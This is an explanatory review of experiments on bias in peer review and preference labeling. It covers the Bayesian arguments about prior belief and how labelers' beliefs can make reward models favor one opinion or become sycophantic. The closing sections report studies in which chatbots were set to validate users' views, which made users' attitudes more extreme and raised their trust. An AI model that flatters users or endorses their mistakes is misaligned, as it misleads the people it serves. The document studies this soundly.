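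Chopra and colleagues also partly separated the preference for positive results from expectations. They told some of the economists what a group of experts had predicted. When the experts had predicted no effect, a null result still suffered the full penalty. When they had predicted a large effect, a null result lost a further 6.3 points of publishability, but its quality ratings did not fall detectably further. The economists may not have shared the experts' expectations, though.

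### Unconventional subjects

Practitioners of alternative medicine have long complained that mainstream journals won't publish their work. To test this, Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000) wrote two versions of a short report on treating obesity, identical except for the treatment. Ernst explains in *Are reviewers biased against unconventional therapies?* that the team found 398 reviewers through Medline, a database of medical research, and randomly assigned each one a version.

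The journalist Geoff Watts gives the details. Both versions described a sound, placebo-controlled trial of an appetite suppressant, which was a drug called hydroxycitrate in the orthodox version and homeopathic sulphur in the unconventional one. The team invented a research institute in Vienna for the supposed authors, and Garrow, who edited a nutrition journal, sent the papers out on the journal's headed notepaper. One of his regular reviewers telephoned to ask why colleagues had received what looked like the same paper with slight changes, but nobody else seems to have noticed.

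Reviewers rated the homeopathic paper significantly lower for importance, on a scale from "trivial even if true" to a major contribution. They also scored eight specific aspects of the paper, including its methodology and reliability, and the versions did not differ significantly on any of them. Watts interprets this to mean that reviewers disliked the homeopathic paper, could not find specific faults in it, and marked it down overall. Garrow was surprised that the gap was so small, and thought a well-run trial of an unconventional treatment would have a good chance of acceptance.

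Green objected in *Biased Reviewers?*, a letter responding to Ernst, that the experiment did not show bias. Green asked whether the treatment was scientifically valid for obesity and whether there was any rational reason to use it. If there was not, reviewers had grounds to examine the paper more closely, and calling the treatment unconventional was bound to make them do so.

The ratings give Green some support. Homeopathic remedies are typically so dilute that little or none of the original substance remains, and a reviewer who knew this could accept that the trial was well run and still doubt that it had discovered anything important. The ratings of importance and methodology fit this explanation. They also fit Watts's, because a reviewer can express a prejudice through a rating of importance without naming a fault. The section "When prior belief should count, and when it should not" discusses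 whether it is rational to doubt a well-run trial because of prior belief.

A later experiment weakens this defense. *Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies* reports on 100 people with a background in psychology. Half read an abstract from a supposed parapsychology study, and the other half read a nearly identical abstract that presented the findings as neuroscience. Participants rated the neuroscience version as more valid and reliable, with stronger findings, so their doubts extended to the quality of the research.

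In the same experiment, participants who scored high on a measure of beliefs and experiences related to parapsychology rated the parapsychology abstract higher than those who scored low. Apparent prejudice against an unconventional field may therefore not be a separate bias, but largely confirmation bias in a group where most people disbelieve the field's claims. If so, a group with more mixed beliefs would show less of this prejudice.

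### Separating belief from the appeal of a positive result

Researchers can measure confirmation bias and positive-outcome bias in the same people by asking about belief first and then varying the result. Allard, Clavien and Molina Pérez (2023) did this in *Nudging accurate scientific communication*, where members of the public imagined they were journalists choosing which research to report. Each person read about one treatment, such as a new blood pressure drug or a course in critical thinking, and said how likely it was to work. They then read about two experiments, one that found an effect and one that did not.

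The experiments also differed in quality. One had a larger sample (200 versus 40 in the published examples), and one had a randomized control group while the other had none. Allard and colleagues assigned these features independently of the results, so the positive finding was as likely to come from the better experiment as the worse one. Participants used a five-point scale to choose how much to emphasize each experiment, from reporting only one, through equal emphasis, to reporting only the other.

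In the second and larger of their two studies, a positive result raised an experiment's score by 0.37 points among people who thought the treatment equally likely to work or not. These people had no belief to confirm, so this is a preference for positive results as such. The effect then grew by 0.29 points for each step of belief, on a scale from −2 (the treatment almost certainly does not work) to 2 (it almost certainly does):

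$$\text{effect of a positive result} = 0.37 + 0.29 \times \text{belief}$$

| Belief about the treatment | Effect of a positive result |
|---|---|
| Almost certainly does not work (−2) | −0.21 |
| Probably does not work (−1) | 0.08 |
| Equally likely either way (0) | 0.37 |
| Probably works (1) | 0.66 |
| Almost certainly works (2) | 0.95 |

For convinced doubters, confirmation bias outweighed the appeal of a positive result, so the formula predicts a slight preference for the null finding. For people who thought the treatment probably worked, both biases favored the positive result. Their preference for it, 0.66 points, was larger than the combined effect of a large sample (0.34) and a randomized control group (0.25). The formula assumes that every step of belief adds the same amount, so the figures at the two ends of the belief scale are less certain than those in the middle.

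This also shows that an experiment can mislead if it ignores belief. When the analysis left out belief, the average effect of a positive result was 0.49 points. Anyone who reported only that number would attribute some of the effect to positive-outcome bias when it came from participants who already believed in the treatment.

Both estimates are fairly precise. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 0.25 to 0.50 for the preference among undecided people and 0.15 to 0.43 for the added effect of each step of belief. An earlier study by the same team found weaker effects. The preference among undecided people was 0.21, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the added effect of each step of belief was 0.25.

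These studies provide limited evidence about reviewers, because the participants were not scientists and were deciding what to put in an article, not rating a method. After exclusions, the earlier study had 736 American workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, and the later one had 1,160 people in Britain recruited through a similar site, Prolific. A journalist can reasonably think that a drug that works makes a better story than one that does not. When Allard and colleagues told participants that a boss or colleague wanted stories that would sell, the preference for positive results grew by 0.49 points. Some of the 0.37 may therefore reflect a judgment about news value, which has no obvious counterpart in reviewing. Confirmation bias is harder to explain this way, because agreeing with the journalist does not make a result more newsworthy.

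### What happens to real submissions

*Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias* (van Lent, Overbeke and Out, 2014) found almost no difference in acceptance rates between drug trials with positive and negative results. If reviewers penalize null results as heavily as some experiments suggest, journals should accept fewer of them. The study covered 15,972 manuscripts from the records of the *BMJ* and seven specialty medical journals, of which 472 were randomized drug trials. The journals published 20.9 percent of the trials with positive results and 20.5 percent of those with negative results. After adjusting for sample size, sponsorship and other differences, the estimated odds of acceptance were the same for both (odds ratio 1.00, 95 percent confidence interval 0.61 to 1.66).

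Editors had rejected nearly half the trials without sending them to reviewers, so the overall figure could hide a bias among the reviewers. But van Lent and colleagues compared accepted papers with those rejected after review, and again found almost no difference (odds ratio 1.04). They cite four earlier studies that examined submissions and had similar findings. Two of these concerned *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, one of the journals in the experiment by Emerson and colleagues.

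There are at least two ways to reconcile the records with the experiments. First, the confidence interval is wide. Negative trials had a 20.5 percent acceptance rate, and the interval allows a rate of about 14 to 30 percent for comparable positive trials, so a moderate bias could have gone undetected. The interval does not allow an effect as large as the one in the antibiotic experiment, where the odds of a favorable recommendation were about nine times higher for the positive version, though that number partly reflects how few people rejected the positive paper. Second, editors may have discounted unfair reports.

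The submissions may also differ in quality. Authors who expect a null result to meet resistance might submit it only if the study is very good. Equal acceptance rates would then be a sign of bias, because the better papers should have been accepted more often. One of the studies of *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* found higher quality among the negative papers. Van Lent and colleagues found no difference in the number of participants or research centers in their sample, but they did not score quality directly. An experiment with matched versions avoids this problem.

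The journals that opened their records may also have been unusually fair. Six of the eight belonged to one publisher, and van Lent and colleagues acknowledge that participating journals may already have had a policy of ignoring the direction of results.

Some experiments found no effect. Abbot and Ernst (1998) sent out a fictitious manuscript and found reviewers no more likely to recommend it when its results were positive. By contrast, Chopra and colleagues cite Brodeur and colleagues (2021), who analyzed real submissions and found that statistical thresholds significantly affected reviewers' recommendations.

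Much of the selection evidently happens before peer review. Positive trials made up 61 percent of the submissions that van Lent and colleagues studied. Allard and colleagues mention a program of social science experiments in which researchers never wrote up 65 percent of the null results, compared with 4.4 percent of the strong positive ones.

### How large and how secure the effects are

Confirmation bias has the broadest support. It has appeared among graduate students, psychologists, parapsychologists, skeptics and members of the public, and it has favored both negative and positive results. Koehler produced it with beliefs he supplied himself. Its size is much less certain. In the formula from Allard and colleagues, moving from firm disbelief to firm belief shifts the preference by 1.16 points on a five-point scale, but other experiments suggest a much weaker effect among people with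 moderate views. Nobody has measured reviewers' beliefs and then followed their judgments of real submissions, so the effect of confirmation bias on what journals publish is unknown.

Researchers have tested positive-outcome bias with reviewers who thought they were assessing genuine work. A reasonable estimate of its usual size is a tenth of the rating scale or less, close to what Elson and colleagues found. The 27-point gap in recommendations at one orthopedic journal shows that it can sometimes be much larger. The experiment that found no effect and the acceptance records make it doubtful that the bias often determines whether a paper is accepted. A slight preference could matter more when a labeler chooses between two similar responses, because no editor can overrule the choice.

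Bias against unconventional subjects is the least well supported of the three. Resch and colleagues found a small difference on one overall rating and none on the specific ones. The parapsychology comparison found differences in perceived validity and reliability, but it used a single pair of abstracts, with 50 readers for each. The readers' own beliefs about parapsychology also accounted for at least some of the variation in their ratings.

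## When prior belief should count, and when it should not

Mahoney and later researchers usually counted it as bias when reviewers rated the same method differently after seeing different results. Reviewers can reasonably reply that a surprising result is itself evidence that something went wrong. If a kitchen scale shows two kilograms for an egg, the scale is probably broken, however good it looks. In *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, Celniker (2022) rejects a version of this argument, attributing it to Baron and Jost (2019), who used it to defend political partisans.

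### The defense in numbers

Take a reviewer who is 90 percent sure of a hypothesis and thinks that 80 percent of studies on the subject are sound. Sound studies point the right way 95 percent of the time. Flawed ones do so half the time, no better than a coin toss. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a study is sound once the reviewer has seen its result:

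$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{result}) = \frac{P(\text{sound})\,P(\text{result} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{sound})\,P(\text{result} \mid \text{sound}) + P(\text{flawed})\,P(\text{result} \mid \text{flawed})}$$

A sound study gives the expected result if the hypothesis is true and the study is right (0.9 × 0.95), or if the hypothesis is false and the study is wrong (0.1 × 0.05). The total probability is 0.86, which leaves 0.14 for the surprising result. A flawed study gives each result with probability 0.5.

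$$\text{expected result: } \frac{0.8 \times 0.86}{0.8 \times 0.86 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 0.87 \qquad \text{surprising result: } \frac{0.8 \times 0.14}{0.8 \times 0.14 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 0.53$$

For a reviewer with the opposite prior (the confidence a person has before seeing the evidence), the two figures swap places. The two reviewers read the same pages and disagree by 34 percentage points about whether the study is sound, yet both reasoned correctly. If they converted these probabilities proportionally into marks on Mahoney's scale from 0 to 6, their marks would differ by about 2 points. Mahoney found a difference of 1.8, and the size of that difference alone doesn't prove that his reviewers made a mistake.

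The effect depends heavily on how confident the reviewer is:

| Confidence in the hypothesis | Chance the study is sound if the result supports it | Chance the study is sound if the result contradicts it | Confidence after a contradicting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 14% |
| 70% | 84% | 72% | 28% |
| 90% | 87% | 53% | 59% |
| 99% | 88% | 32% | 94% |

Reviewers with no prior view should trust the study equally whether its result is positive or negative. The defense based on prior belief therefore doesn't apply to the preference for positive results that Allard and colleagues found among undecided people.

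When reviewers are confident in a belief, an unwelcome result lowers the estimate much more than a welcome one raises it. At 90 percent confidence, the drop is 27 points and the rise is 7. Reviewers' recommendations in Mahoney's study roughly followed this pattern, and Celniker found that partisans marked down unwelcome studies more than they marked up welcome ones. A reasonable reviewer would show the same asymmetry, so it is not enough to show prejudice.

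Under this defense, anyone who uses a surprising result to doubt the study must also count it against the hypothesis. The last column shows that a reviewer who was 90 percent confident in the hypothesis should drop to 59 percent. A reviewer who marks down the method but stays 90 percent sure has left out this second adjustment.

The homeopathy experiment raised the question of whether it is rational to doubt a well-run trial. Suppose a reviewer is 99 percent sure that homeopathic sulphur cannot treat obesity, then reads a trial in which it seems to work. By the same arithmetic, the reviewer should put the chance that the trial was sound at 32 percent and remain 94 percent sure that sulphur cannot treat obesity. Even a sound trial could be wrong, since one sound study in twenty gives the wrong result in this example. Green was right that such doubt can be rational, but it doesn't justify marking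 down the trial's sample size.

### Flaws the reviewer can and cannot see

The calculation concerns problems that the reviewer can't see in the paper, such as an assistant breaking the blinding, someone miscoding the data, or the team running five analyses and reporting one. A surprising result makes all of these more likely, but it doesn't change the methods the paper describes. Celniker finds it hard to think of an unbiased reason to call a particular sample size less adequate because the result was unwelcome. Similarly, if the murder rate is a poor measure of violent crime, it is a poor measure whether or not executions seem to reduce it.

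Koehler's experiments fit this distinction fairly well, since agreement affected his raters' general verdicts more than their answers to specific questions. MacCoun cites Koehler's paper, *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, in support of the Bayesian position. On that view, people with different priors may reach different conclusions, as long as they judge the strength of the evidence soundly and combine that judgment coherently with their priors. But MacCoun adds that much of the research finds bias in how people judge the strength of the evidence, which this view does not justify.

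In four experiments, Celniker had 4,010 participants rate specific aspects of a study's method, either before or after learning its results. In all four, prior beliefs influenced the ratings more among people who knew the results than among like-minded people who did not. Knowing the results gave people more information, which could justify letting their beliefs affect a general verdict on the study, but it is a poor reason to let those beliefs affect a judgment of whether the sample was adequate.

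But Celniker goes too far in arguing that the defense fails if there is any doubt about the truth. The worked example starts from 90 percent confidence, not certainty. Celniker also worries, following Ditto and colleagues (2019), that marking down unwelcome evidence creates a "closed circuit" that keeps people from correcting a false belief. That danger comes from counting the belief twice. A reviewer who follows Bayes' rule avoids it, because their confidence still falls from 90 to 59 percent.

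### Counting a belief twice

The two opposed reviewers disagree about whether the study is sound, but they should agree about how strongly its result bears on the hypothesis. The surprising result has a probability of 0.86 if the hypothesis is false and 0.14 if it is true, a ratio of about six to one. A reviewer's prior confidence in the hypothesis does not change that ratio, so in this example it should affect only their judgment of whether the study is probably sound, not their judgment of how strong the evidence is.

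Now suppose the reviewer first lowers the chance of soundness to 53 percent because the result was surprising, then uses the lower figure to decide how much the result should count. The ratio shrinks to less than three to one, and the reviewer ends up 76 percent confident in the belief instead of 59. The reviewer has counted the belief twice, first to discount the evidence and then to decide how far the discounted evidence should change it. Lord, Ross and Lepper made a similar complaint about their students, in a passage that MacCoun quotes. They objected less to the students' biased reading of the evidence than to their then treating it as further support for the belief that had biased the reading.

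An editor can count the reviewers' prior belief more than once by treating their reports as independent findings about the method. Suppose three reviewers, each 90 percent sure of the hypothesis, read a study with a surprising result, find no flaws in the paper, and each report a 53 percent chance that the study is sound. Each report lowers the odds of soundness from 4:1 to 1.12:1, a factor of 0.28. An editor who applied that factor three times would get a chance of about 8 percent. For anyone who shares the reviewers' prior, the chance is still 53 percent, because all three are reacting to the same surprising result.

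Reviewers can prevent this by writing that the method looks sound but earlier evidence makes them doubt the result. The editor can then count that doubt once. A standard preference label can't include such a remark. If a hundred labelers learned the same thing from the same textbook, the reward model receives a hundred choices, with no sign that they share one source.

### Looking harder at unwelcome results

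Reviewers' limited time may also justify some of the uneven error detection that Mahoney and Emerson et al. found. In the worked example, a study with a surprising result has a 47 percent chance of being flawed, and one with an expected result has a 13 percent chance. A reviewer who has time to check only one of them is almost four times as likely to be checking a flawed study if they choose the surprising one. This would explain the result of the antibiotic experiment only if the reviewers expected one regimen to do better.

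In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Kelly explains why a fault still counts when prior belief prompted the search for it. Cebes, a character in Plato, doubts that the soul is immortal, and Socrates gives him an argument that it is. In one version of Kelly's example, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake, and he looks no further. In the other, the same suspicion makes him read more closely, and he finds that a word changes its meaning halfway through. His prior belief led him to the mistake, but he rejects the argument because of the mistake itself, which would be just as real if an admirer of Socrates had found it.

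Kelly treats how much scrutiny an argument deserves as a practical question, which may depend on whether one has a plane to catch. How confident to be afterward is a separate question, and uneven checking makes it harder to answer. Suppose reviewers receive 100 flawed papers, half supporting what they believe and half contradicting it. If they catch 25 percent of the flawed papers they agree with and 71 percent of those they disagree with, the rates at which Mahoney's reviewers caught an accidental error, about 52 get through, and 72 percent of those support the reviewers' belief. Each reviewer may have spent their time sensibly and made only true criticisms, yet the published record would still favor what they believe.

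A labeler has less excuse than a reviewer for checking unevenly, because the labeler's task is to compare two responses. A labeler who finds an invented citation in response B can't conclude from it that A is better without checking A's citations too.

### Whether biased ratings show motivated reasoning

Ratings alone can't show whether a reviewer was influenced by wishes or by expectations. Many psychologists attribute biased ratings to motivated reasoning, in which people handle evidence differently because they want a particular conclusion to be true. But the reviewer in the worked example has expectations and no wishes, and still gives different ratings.

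Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, gave 124 students arguments about issues such as animal testing and school uniforms. Each student read six arguments for a policy on one issue, six against a policy on another, and three on each side of a third. The students rated arguments higher when they already agreed with them. Even so, their opinions moved in the direction of the one-sided arguments they read, whichever side they started on, and hardly moved on average after a mixed set. Bardolph and Coulson conclude that the students updated their beliefs much as Bayes' rule would suggest, despite the biased ratings. A labeling project collects the ratings but not the updated beliefs, so its data could still be biased even if its labelers update their beliefs in this way.

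*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) argues that people who become more extreme after reading mixed evidence may be reasoning correctly. In one of the paper's models, Alice is 80 percent sure that the death penalty deters crime, but thinks that most experts probably disagree with her. She also assumes that when the experts are wrong, their bias makes studies no more reliable than a coin toss. Bob makes the same assumption about bias but holds the opposite views on deterrence and on what most experts believe. After they read one study on each side, Alice's confidence in deterrence should, by the rules of probability, rise from 80 to about 88 percent, and Bob's should fall from 20 to about 12. In the simpler example above, which leaves out beliefs about experts, two opposing studies would cancel out and leave both people where they started. Jern and colleagues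 claim only that the data from the 1979 death penalty experiment cannot rule out this kind of reasoning, not that the students used it.

Motivated reasoning is easier to identify when the motive has no bearing on the truth. Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015), in *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, asked 101 people to judge six invented research reports. Three supported morally offensive hypotheses, such as the claim that men are more successful than women because they have more cognitive capacity. Participants rated the offensive studies as less well conducted than the neutral ones (3.36 out of 5, compared with 3.76) and scored them lower on four other questions. A claim's offensiveness is not evidence that it is false, so the Bayesian defense does not apply if the two sets were equally believable beforehand.

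In a preliminary test, 40 students rated the credibility of the three neutral hypotheses at about 2.4 out of 5 on average and that of the three offensive ones at about 1.7. Almost all of this gap came from one neutral claim, that regular breakfasts help people keep a healthy weight. Expectation could therefore explain part of the result. Colombo and colleagues also found that paying people to be accurate did not reduce the effect, which makes carelessness a less likely cause.

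Celniker measured feelings and expectations separately and found that each affected the ratings, although the two were closely linked. Wishes and expectations probably both contribute, in proportions that vary with the subject.

### When a belief-confirming label is a mistake

Whether a belief-confirming label is an error depends on how good the labeler's belief is as evidence about the responses.

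The pharmacist who rejects a dangerous dose knows the right answer, so the label is correct even though it would change if the belief did. The pharmacist doesn't need to find the faulty step in the response. Kelly similarly allows that Zeno's contemporaries could reasonably reject his proofs that motion is impossible without being able to say what was wrong with them.

The pharmacist may also demand stronger evidence before endorsing a high dose than before rejecting it. Under a simple rule from MacCoun, the confidence needed to accept a claim is the harm of wrongly accepting it divided by the combined harm of wrongly accepting it and wrongly rejecting it. If endorsing a dangerous dose is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the pharmacist should be at least 90 percent sure before endorsing it. MacCoun notes that this justifies making different decisions, but not judging the strength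 of the evidence differently.

A labeler can be certain and still be wrong, so the project needs an outside check. It can compare the label with a dosing reference, or test the labeler on similar questions whose answers the project already has. Even when the labeler does know the answer, that knowledge should affect only judgments of correctness. If the form asks which response is more clearly written, the pharmacist should be able to choose the one with the wrong dose.

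Suppose the pharmacist remembers an outdated limit and rejects the response that gives the current one. The label is wrong, as the same reference would show, but the pharmacist may still have reasoned well. Someone who is 90 percent sure should change their mind only for evidence that is more than nine times as likely if they are wrong as if they are right. A fluent paragraph rarely meets that standard, but a link to the current guideline probably does. If the pharmacist refuses to open the link because they assume it is mistaken, they are reasoning badly, even if the old limit is correct. Kelly points out that a person who reasons this way ends up agreeing with whichever of two equally reliable authorities they consulted first.

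If three labelers are each right 90 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97 percent of the time. But if all three learned the outdated limit, they will agree on the wrong answer.

Some factual questions, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, have a right answer that informed people disagree about. A labeler who knows they disagree should usually be close to undecided, and so has little reason to prefer a response for its conclusion. A labeler who does so anyway is usually overconfident, even if later research proves them right. It is better to judge each response by how accurately it represents the evidence, including the evidence against its own conclusion, because labelers on both sides can check this.

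The Bayesian defense does not apply to questions of value, such as whether abortion is wrong, because they have no result that a project could check. A label that follows the labeler's values is accurate if the project asked which response the labeler personally prefers, but it is an error if the project asked which response would be most useful to people with differing values. A project can test for this error by showing labelers responses that argue opposite sides with equal care and checking whether they rate the reasoning differently.

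## How a labeler's beliefs can decide a label

Suppose a user writes, "I'm sure a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Am I right?" One response says yes and the other says no. The labeler comparing them knows the user's opinion and may also have one, and either opinion can influence which response the labeler chooses.

### Self-agreement and siding with the user

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer two explanations for why labelers would reward a response that endorses a user's mistake. One is self-agreement, a preference for the response that matches the labeler's own belief. A labeler who shares the mistake will tend to think the endorsement is correct. The other is siding with the user, a preference for the response that supports the user's stated view, whatever the labeler believes. A labeler who knows the view is mistaken may still choose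 the endorsement because it seems kinder or spares the user embarrassment.

For the minimum wage prompt, the two preferences work like this:

| Labeler's own belief | Self-agreement favors | Siding with the user favors |
|---|---|---|
| It reduces employment | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| It does not | "No" | "Yes" |
| No view | Neither | "Yes" |

A labeler may prefer responses that match their own beliefs and may also prefer responses that agree with the user. When the labeler and the user agree, both preferences favor the same response, so nobody can tell from the label which one affected the choice. When they disagree, the two preferences favor different responses. If the prompt states no view, only the first preference can affect the choice.

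When the labeler and the user are different people, only self-agreement, meaning the labeler chose a response because it matched their own belief, makes a label belief-confirming. If the labeler held the opposite belief, a choice based on self-agreement would reverse, but a choice based on what the user said would not.

If independent labelers favor their own beliefs, the reward model learns to give higher scores to the answer most of them believe, for every user, including those who disagree with it. This model favors one opinion but isn't sycophantic. A reward model becomes sycophantic if its labelers side with users, because it then learns to give higher scores to whatever answer each user already believes.

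This difference disappears under author-coupled labeling, where the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, as when chatbot users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The labeler's belief is then also the user's belief, so labelers who merely favor their own opinions will still train a sycophantic reward model.

Recruiting labelers with opposing views can cancel out self-agreement among independent labelers, but it would not help when labelers write their own prompts. Half the labelers would write that a higher minimum wage reduces employment and reward "yes", while the other half would write the opposite and reward "no". Because these preferences belong to different prompts, they would not offset each other, and together they would teach the reward model to reward answers that agree with whoever is asking.

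### The author-coupling conjecture

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models, and the models trained with them, become more sycophantic when people label responses to their own prompts than when independent people do the labeling. They reason that people who state a misconception in a prompt usually believe it, while an independent labeler may not.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a fifth of all labelers hold a certain misconception, and 60 percent of them prefer a response that endorses it to one that corrects it. Among labelers who know better, 35 percent choose the endorsement, perhaps out of politeness. If the prompts were written by people who hold the misconception and they also label the responses, the endorsement wins 60 percent of the time, but with independent labelers it wins only 40 percent of the time (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 35). Under the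 Bradley-Terry formula, switching to independent labelers moves the endorsement's reward from 0.41 above the correction's to 0.41 below it.

Independent labeling helps much less with common misconceptions. If four fifths of the labelers held the misconception, the response endorsing it would still win 55 percent of the time.

Even if the conjecture is correct, self-agreement might not be the reason. People who wrote the prompt have pride at stake and may enjoy being told they are right more than a stranger enjoys reading it. A project could separate these effects by showing the same pair of responses to the prompt writer, a stranger who shares the writer's belief, and a stranger who does not. The difference between the two strangers' labels would measure self-agreement, and the difference between the prompt writer's labels and those of the like-minded stranger would measure the effect of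 having written the prompt.

The conjecture could also fail in ordinary labeling projects, because paid workers who write prompts on assignment may not believe what they write. A worker who knowingly gives an invented user a false belief has no reason to judge the responses as that user would.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and nobody else seems to have published a test of it. They ran their experiments on existing public reward models and did not compare ways of collecting labels. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) has the nearest design. In that study, the person who had taken part in a dialogue and outsiders answered the same questions about it. The study was about how similar the speakers' styles seemed, not what anyone believed, but the same design would work for testing author coupling.

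### Political arguments of known quality

*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2025) reports the experiments that most resemble the reviewer studies. Participants from the recruitment site Prolific first rated eight political claims, such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S.", on a scale from extremely false to extremely true. They then rated the quality of an argument about each claim.

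In the first two experiments, the good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while the bad ones only restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. In a preliminary test, the researchers showed 49 people good and bad arguments side by side to check that the good ones seemed better.

Participants rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but whether an argument agreed with their own beliefs affected their ratings roughly three times as much as its quality did, according to *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025). Deans-Browne and Singmann wondered whether asking about beliefs first had suggested to participants that their beliefs were relevant. In the second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, and the order made no apparent difference.

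The "three times" figure does not mean that belief outweighs quality for everyone. In their abstract, Deans-Browne and Singmann compare the "maximum effect" of belief with that of quality, and conclude more cautiously that belief matters at least as much. The maximum effect of belief is the gap between people at opposite ends of the scale, and most disagreements are milder. The ratio also depends on how bad the bad arguments are, since worse ones would make quality look more important.

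In a later experiment by the same group, *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), 112 participants rated arguments from 1 to 6. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than arguments whose evidence contradicted itself. Ratings also rose by 0.20 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.25) for each step up the seven-point belief scale, or 1.2 points from one end to the other. It therefore took a difference of more than three steps in belief to match the difference in quality.

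These figures allow a rough prediction about pairs. Suppose a labeler compares a good argument for a conclusion they reject with a self-contradictory argument for the opposite conclusion, which they accept. If they score each one as the participants did, the gap in favor of the good argument is

$$0.68 - 2 \times 0.20 \times d$$

where *d* is the number of steps between the labeler's belief and the neutral midpoint. The 2 is there because the belief raises one score and lowers the other.

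| Labeler's distance from neutral | Lead of the better argument |
|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.68 |
| 1 step | 0.28 |
| 2 steps | −0.12 |
| 3 steps (the end of the scale) | −0.52 |

Labelers with mild opinions would still tend to choose the better argument, while those with strong opinions would tend to choose the worse one. When two responses are equally good, even a mild opinion could decide the label. This prediction assumes that people compare two arguments the same way they rate each one alone, which these experiments did not test. Seeing the arguments side by side might make the contradictions easier to notice, although the students in the 1979 death penalty experiment read both sides and still were not even-handed.

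Labelers usually work from written instructions, while participants in most of these experiments had little guidance. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues did tell people to judge how well the evidence supported the conclusion, which leaves less room for personal opinion than asking which response is better. Belief still had a larger maximum effect than quality. The instruction may have reduced the bias, but everyone received it, so there was no group without it for comparison.

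#### The same sentences in a different order

Roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans took part in the third of Deans-Browne and Singmann's experiments, and some of the arguments contained evidence on both sides. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) includes an argument of this type. It begins with the claim that abortions are safe and protect lives, followed by the claim that abortion promotes the idea that human lives are disposable. It then returns to women's bodily autonomy and ends with the conclusion that abortion should stay legal.

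For each topic, Deans-Browne and Singmann built a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument from nearly the same sentences, reordered to end in opposite conclusions. Hedrih reports that participants on each side rated the version that matched their own politics higher. The two versions were nearly matched, as in Mahoney's experiment, but here the raters came from both sides. If one order had simply read better, both groups should have preferred it.

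The conclusion did change, so participants may have been rating it instead of the reasoning. That would be no better for a labeling project, because a labeler who means to reward good reasoning would produce the same label whether a welcome conclusion swayed their judgment of the reasoning or they rated the conclusion directly.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues conclude that memory cannot explain the ratings. They tested whether people who agree with an argument recall other evidence for it and give the argument credit for that evidence. If so, people should sometimes remember reading supporting points that were not there. A surprise memory test did not show this pattern consistently across arguments.

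These experiments all measured beliefs that people already had, and people with different politics also differ in other ways, such as which facts they know. Deans-Browne told Hedrih that the next step was to change participants' beliefs directly and see whether their ratings changed. No results seem to have appeared yet. Koehler's experiment, which gave graduate students beliefs about fictitious issues, is still the better evidence that belief causes the difference in ratings.

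Participants in these experiments had no user to side with, because nobody was asking a question or stating a view. The results are evidence that people favor material that agrees with their own beliefs, at least on political subjects they feel strongly about. The effect would probably be much weaker for a prompt about tax software or houseplants.

### Rating a chatbot that takes your side

In experiments on sycophantic chatbots, people usually discuss their own opinions or conduct and then rate the chatbot. The ratings therefore combine people's preference for answers that match their own beliefs with any pleasure they take in being supported.

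*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans from Prolific discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their view, one instructed to question it, or one given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and the third tested models from several companies.

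People preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose to use them over the disagreeable ones. They also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The second judgment was partly fair, because a chatbot instructed to challenge someone's view will argue mostly for the other side. But the agreeable chatbots also presented facts selectively, and Rathje and colleagues found that this was what made people's attitudes more extreme.

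Asking labelers which response is less biased may not produce fairer labels, because they could answer sincerely and still pick the response that agrees with them.

The third experiment also tested facts and validation separately. Some agreeable chatbots offered supporting facts, while others just told people they were right. People's enjoyment of the conversation depended mainly on the validation. A thumbs-up that reflects enjoyment could therefore reward validation even when the response contains no supporting evidence.

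The conversations also affected the beliefs people brought to the rating. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that, in one of the experiments, talking to the agreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. These changes are small, but a user who rates a response after a long, agreeable conversation may hold the belief a little more firmly than at the start.

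#### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal disputes instead of politics. In two of their experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Each participant read one AI response, which either defended the person's behavior or agreed with the Reddit readers. In another experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified or as unjustified.

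Participants who received the affirming response rated its quality higher on a seven-point scale, by 0.64 and 0.90 points in the imagined disputes and by 0.46 points in the real ones. They also trusted the affirming AI more and were more willing to use it again.

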